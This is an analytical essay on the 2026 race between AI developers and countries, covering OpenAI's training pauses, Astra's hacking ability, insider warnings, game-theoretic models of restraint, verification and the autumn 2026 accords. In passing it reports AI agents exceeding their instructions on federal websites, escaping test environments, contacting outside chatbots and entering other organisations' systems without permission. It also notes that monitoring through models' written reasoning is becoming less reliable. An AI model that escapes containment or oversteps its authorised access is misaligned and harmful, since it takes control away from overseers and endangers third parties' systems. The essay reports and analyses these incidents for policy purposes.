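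Some of that cost will last. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says it will not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In early July, tests had resumed even though nobody understood what had gone wrong.

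Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, is a clearer case because OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reaches the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached that level, and slowed the model's development as the framework required.

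Anthropic did not match the pause. It said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore slowed down while its closest rival kept going, a unilateral restraint that Anthropic declines to promise in its revised policy. However, Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes by Claude models, which it blamed on faulty network settings during tests with an outside partner. The newspaper adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

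OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Beijing Business Today gives another trigger, an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company decided not to restart that training run, losing work it had already paid for.

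These delays are limited evidence. They followed embarrassing incidents, when OpenAI was under pressure from legislators and the press, so they do not show what it would do if only its own researchers knew of a problem. They were also brief. OpenAI released Astra in September, about a month after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October. OpenAI kept its position after stopping for a few weeks, although the race argument predicts that a developer that stops alone will lose it.

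Developers have also accepted commercial costs. Anthropic, for example, gave up early sales of Mythos Preview. But competition weakened some safeguards too. Complaints from security teams led OpenAI to offer a model that refuses less. Vetting that model's users may have kept most of the protection, so the change is not clearly a shortcut.

### What insiders say

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," Coxon wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

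Hubinger agreed with only part of this. The reply confirms that people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. On the company's conduct, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but admitted that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The two colleagues could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a responsible person should stay.

Coxon had inside knowledge of one of the two companies and gave up a job over this, so the fear is probably sincere. The two researchers' testimony supports the view that Anthropic moves faster than some of its own staff think safe, but in the remarks Axios quotes, neither names a test that Anthropic dropped or a launch that it rushed.

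Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, gave a second-hand account of "real concern" among OpenAI researchers after the break-in, because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly called racing at all costs absurd. Senior staff who speak this openly are presumably not hiding their doubts from their managers, so a company can know about a danger and still not slow down.

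Outsiders have questioned whether competition is the real obstacle to safety. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, told Axios that the companies could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. A developer that cuts safety work only because its rivals might do the same should welcome a rule that binds them all. Opposing such a rule suggests that it also objects to the work itself. However, OpenAI may have objected to the particular bills, and a state audit requirement would not bind developers in China.

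### Looking for a pattern

Individual cases can mislead because a company that publishes detailed promises gives critics more to criticize. Independent graders partly avoid this problem by assessing every developer on the same questions. In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D each, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F each.

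In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, but companies have a reason to keep security measures secret, and the method cannot distinguish a secret measure from a missing one.

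All these companies faced strong competition, yet their results differ widely, so competition alone does not determine how much safety work a developer does and reports. The leading companies also did better than those behind them, which fits the prediction that developers take more risks when they are behind. But the leaders may have done better because they have more money and larger safety teams, or because the American graders chose criteria that suit American companies.

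The claim about competition concerns change from one release to the next, which neither source measures. The most useful data would be how long each developer tested each model, but developers do not routinely publish comparable figures. The reported fall in testing time from six months to less than a week compares only two OpenAI models, two years apart. Over that time, competition increased, OpenAI automated many of its tests, and it began releasing smaller updates more often. Any of these changes would shorten testing.

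With dated records and a list of the tests a developer originally planned, researchers could check whether it tests for less time when a rival is about to launch a similar model. Anthropic now promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Such a review could catch broken promises but would miss any that the company had already removed.

### Rival companies or rival countries

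Anthropic and OpenAI both cite other developers when they explain weaker safety rules. Anthropic's argument for its revised policy is about "other frontier AI developers" and a collective action problem among them, and OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer". Either phrase could include a Chinese company, but neither explanation mentions China, military advantage or competition in cyber operations.

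American officials are the ones who cite China as a reason not to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month, on the weekend of OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. OpenAI had paused anyway. It had also told the administration in advance that it would delay Astra, and there is no public sign that officials tried to stop it. The clearest case of a government pressing a developer to loosen its limits is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

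Developers have treated the spread of hacking ability mostly as a reason for caution. OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model might be able to break into. After the break-in, OpenAI warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities, and Pachocki said preparing for that was urgent. A developer could use the same forecast to argue that delay is pointless, since attackers will get such a model anyway. OpenAI's clause about rivals would allow it to make that argument, provided it did so publicly.

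## The argument that no one can slow down alone

On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios quotes him as saying. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. **The rival will not stop.** If the United States slows down, China carries on at the same speed.
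2. **The rival's lead would be worse than the danger of going fast.** Speed may cause accidents, but losing would cost more.
3. **No agreement can be checked.** If both sides promised to slow down, the honest one would fall behind.

Companies make the same argument about each other. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because its rivals might carry on. OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks hours after Anthropic broke with the Pentagon. Axios concluded that if one company refuses to do something on safety grounds, another will probably do it instead.

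Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts part of this reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published two days before Bessent spoke, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". But he also writes that no lab understands how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and its tests suggest that this is becoming less reliable.

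Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until all developers share the same safety requirements. The essay proposes making companies' own safety frameworks mandatory and having auditors, governments or international bodies enforce them. A developer can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down but keep racing as long as others do. But Pachocki also says that OpenAI will hold back its own models "unilaterally" when necessary, which Bessent's argument rules out.

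### Would China stop?

Bessent's statement combines two predictions. The first is that China would carry on if the United States paused alone, which is probably right because Chinese companies want to win customers and catch up with American companies. The second is that China would refuse a pause that applied to both countries, which nobody has tested.

Washington has shown little interest in testing this argument. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American message at the February summit as "the rejection of global governance". China has taken the opposite position in public. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, China supported multilateral oversight of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, and Xi proposed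 a World AI Cooperation Organization soon afterwards.

China gives up little by taking these positions. A country that is behind gains from rules that hold back the leader, and proposing an organisation is much easier than stopping a training run. Still, Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so Beijing might give up less than Bessent assumes by accepting a limit on the most extreme systems.

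### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the risks of speed?

Rendall and colleagues point out that if people lost control of AI, the winner of the race would suffer too. Taken literally, "nothing else matters" would mean that no risk from moving fast, including this one, could justify a delay.

Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points and lower the chance of losing control of AI by 2 points. The pause would be worthwhile if losing control were more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. People can reasonably disagree about these numbers, but Bessent considered only the harm from a Chinese lead.

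The length of the pause matters as well. American models lead the best open-weight ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber skills, so a two-week delay would take up only a small part of that lead. The administration's June executive order provides for up to 30 days of screening before release, and its export order took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days. Trump also said in September that the United States was leading China by a lot. If so, it would still be ahead after a short delay. Bessent's argument is much stronger against a pause with no end date, and it would also be much stronger if AI began to speed up research so much that a few weeks decided who stays ahead.

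Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. Hospitals and power companies will need AI that can find their weaknesses before an attacker's AI does. The argument applies especially to hacking, because open-weight models with similar skills follow so soon.

However, defenders need more help fixing flaws than finding them. By November, maintainers had marked only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as fixed. A stronger model would add to the backlog unless it also wrote patches that maintainers trusted. A developer could pause training its next model and use the computing power to help fix flaws that its current model has found. Pachocki warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

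### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan used the takeoff model described earlier to calculate what happens if one of three racing labs slows down. At the start, each lab devotes 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The other two labs then adjust to the cautious lab's choice.

| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three do | Part of the full benefit that one lab achieves |
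|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Gan rightly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but one lab out of three still achieves over a quarter of the rule's benefit, not far below its proportional share of a third. Its rivals also slow down a little, presumably because they have one fewer serious competitor. With a smaller commercial prize, however, Gan finds that rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

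By Gan's formulas, a lab that alone cut its research share to 0.06% would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. It would be about a fifth worse off, even allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival would be more than twice as well off. If all three labs slowed down together, each would be more than three times as well off as in the race.

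In this model, a lab that slows down alone gives up a lot but still does some real good. The model also shows why a voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down would be fragile, since each could gain by secretly speeding up again. The exact figures deserve little weight because they rest on an assumed 75% risk and the model leaves out foreign rivals.

### Do the companies want a common rule?

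Axios reported in early 2026 that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames AI companies for the race they complain about, because they stalled binding rules for years. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite".

Pachocki's essay makes the second charge more pointed because it calls for mandatory safety requirements that outside auditors could enforce, the kind of rule Bores accuses OpenAI of fighting. If OpenAI objected only to the details of particular bills, it could show this by supporting one it finds acceptable.

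As a counterpoint, Axios cites OpenAI's work on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company did not have one yet but said, "My preferred policy is to have one." Such a policy would be useful, but it wouldn't address the complaint about audits.

Tegmark's argument works better for the race between companies than for the race between countries. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but it would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are one another's closest competitors, so the law would remove much of the reason each gives for not slowing down alone.

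### What inspectors could verify

Governments have signed useful treaties without being able to check everything. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. An AI agreement could likewise start with the parts that outsiders can see:

- **Data centres.** Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Satellites, power records and chip sales can reveal most of these sites.
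- **Training runs.** From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Telling them apart would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside, and companies would worry about their secrets.
- **Models.** A body like AISI can measure the hacking skill of any model it is able to run. It cannot test one that a developer keeps hidden.
- **Exploits.** A stockpile of exploits fits on a memory stick. The encrypted comparison that Reinhold and colleagues designed could reveal exploits that two states both hold, but not those that only one has.

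Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Inspectors who counted chips could estimate how quickly a country might build better models but could not tell which networks its existing models had entered.

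A ban that covered only hacking skill would also be nearly impossible to write, because a model needs much the same skill to repair software. A limit on large training runs would avoid that problem. It would slow the growth of hacking ability along with all other abilities, but it would not affect existing models and exploits.

Verification can be imperfect as long as it reveals cheating before the cheater gains a useful lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a six-month delay in detection gave the cheating firm a lead of three months' work, so monthly inspections would leave much less to gain. The claim that no agreement can be checked is therefore nearly true for exploits but too sweeping for large training runs.

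### What the agreements of 2026 require

Governments and companies made several attempts at joint restraint in the autumn of 2026. None of them limits how fast anyone develops AI.

| Initiative | Who is involved | What they promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls and checks, outside audits, board oversight | Penalties, limits on speed |
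| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | Deadlines, common limits on risk |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | António Guterres | Nothing yet; he asks for a global framework within a year | Agreement by governments |
| US–China talks | Mainly researchers | Shared definitions and recommendations | A government agreement, as of summer 2026 |

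OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House safety accord on "super intelligence", which is simply Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. Independent board members should receive the results and see that problems get fixed.

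The last layer addresses a real weakness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to dismiss such warnings if the people giving them also reported to independent directors.

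But the accord does little to help rivals trust each other. Gan points out that companies do not have to publish the audits, so Anthropic would not learn from the accord whether OpenAI had passed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. If the audits made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel 26 to 34% of the safety gain.

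Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

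The Paris Call acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of AI alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

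That criticism seems fair, since "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide when outside testers may see its model. The promise to share alerts about serious incidents is more useful, because a company can keep it without waiting for Google or China. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists faster alerts among the French president's aims, along with independent public assessments of models and accountability for developers.

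UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework for AI that includes independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting on AI. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. The United States took part in the meeting only at working level. A framework agreed within a year might therefore do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

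Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in October 2025, but the United States and China still had no joint framework on AI by the following summer, according to China Focus. Researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have kept talking. They have held twelve rounds of discussions since 2019 and published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. Inspectors would need a shared glossary like this, because the two countries cannot limit "frontier models" until they agree on what the phrase means.

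In March 2024 a separate group of American, Chinese and other researchers met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and helping to develop weapons. These researchers can advise governments but cannot commit them to anything. China Focus adds that the Americans in such talks rarely mix with the people who brief Congress, and that foreigners often can't tell whether a Chinese participant is giving a personal view or the state's.

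### Competition law

American antitrust law limits what rival companies may agree to do. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge many others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

A joint pause is legally awkward because it resembles an agreement to restrict output, which cartels use to raise prices. Gan's common rule has the same problem because it sets the speed that maximises the labs' joint payoff. The rule is meant to avoid a catastrophe, but customers would still wait longer for better products.

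Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage even harmless cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The answer has since become less clear in one respect, because the federal antitrust agencies' joint guidelines, which recognised the benefits of cooperation between competitors, stopped representing their position in 2024. According to Gan, even the White House accord may raise legal questions because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

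The legal risk varies with the kind of cooperation. Felstead lists joint safety tests, shared computing power, exchanges of safety methods and an agreed pause. Two labs that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, can still release them whenever they like. They would face legal trouble if they used their meetings to exchange prices or launch dates.

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by protecting specified safety work from antitrust claims. It could also limit the speed of development by law, so that companies would not need an agreement with each other. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. Antitrust law may explain why the labs have not agreed on a pause, but not why a company would oppose a public rule that applied to all of them.

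### Cooperation without slowing down

Some kinds of cooperation make sense even for a developer that intends to keep racing. The easiest is reporting software flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all depend on widely used software such as Linux, so when one of them reports a flaw, the fix may protect its own servers as well as its rivals'. The developer gives up none of its lead, because it keeps the model that found the flaw.

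The same can be true across borders, since a patch protects a Chinese hospital as well as an American one. But governments have more reason than companies to keep a flaw secret, because their own intelligence services may be using it.

Incident alerts carry slightly more risk for the lab that sends them. If one lab's agents escape from a test environment, a prompt warning lets other labs check theirs for the same weakness. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident too. Each lab would have benefited from hearing about the others' mistakes earlier. But an alert is embarrassing, may lead to a lawsuit, and can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, which, based on Ding's model, could make a rival speed up.

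The labs can already exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that it has published very few details of how the agreement works, so outsiders cannot tell whether members report incidents promptly or at all.

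Defensive tools are harder to share because OpenAI and Anthropic sell them. A company may give free access to volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who could not pay much anyway, but it has little reason to give a rival the system that makes its product better. It would lose less by sharing safety methods that customers never see, such as ways to detect an agent leaving its test environment.

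None of this gives defenders more time before the next model arrives. It could even help developers justify going faster if each release seems safer than the last. Felstead hopes instead that working together will reduce hostility between labs. If it does, the effect could be large, since lower enmity sharply reduced the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race.
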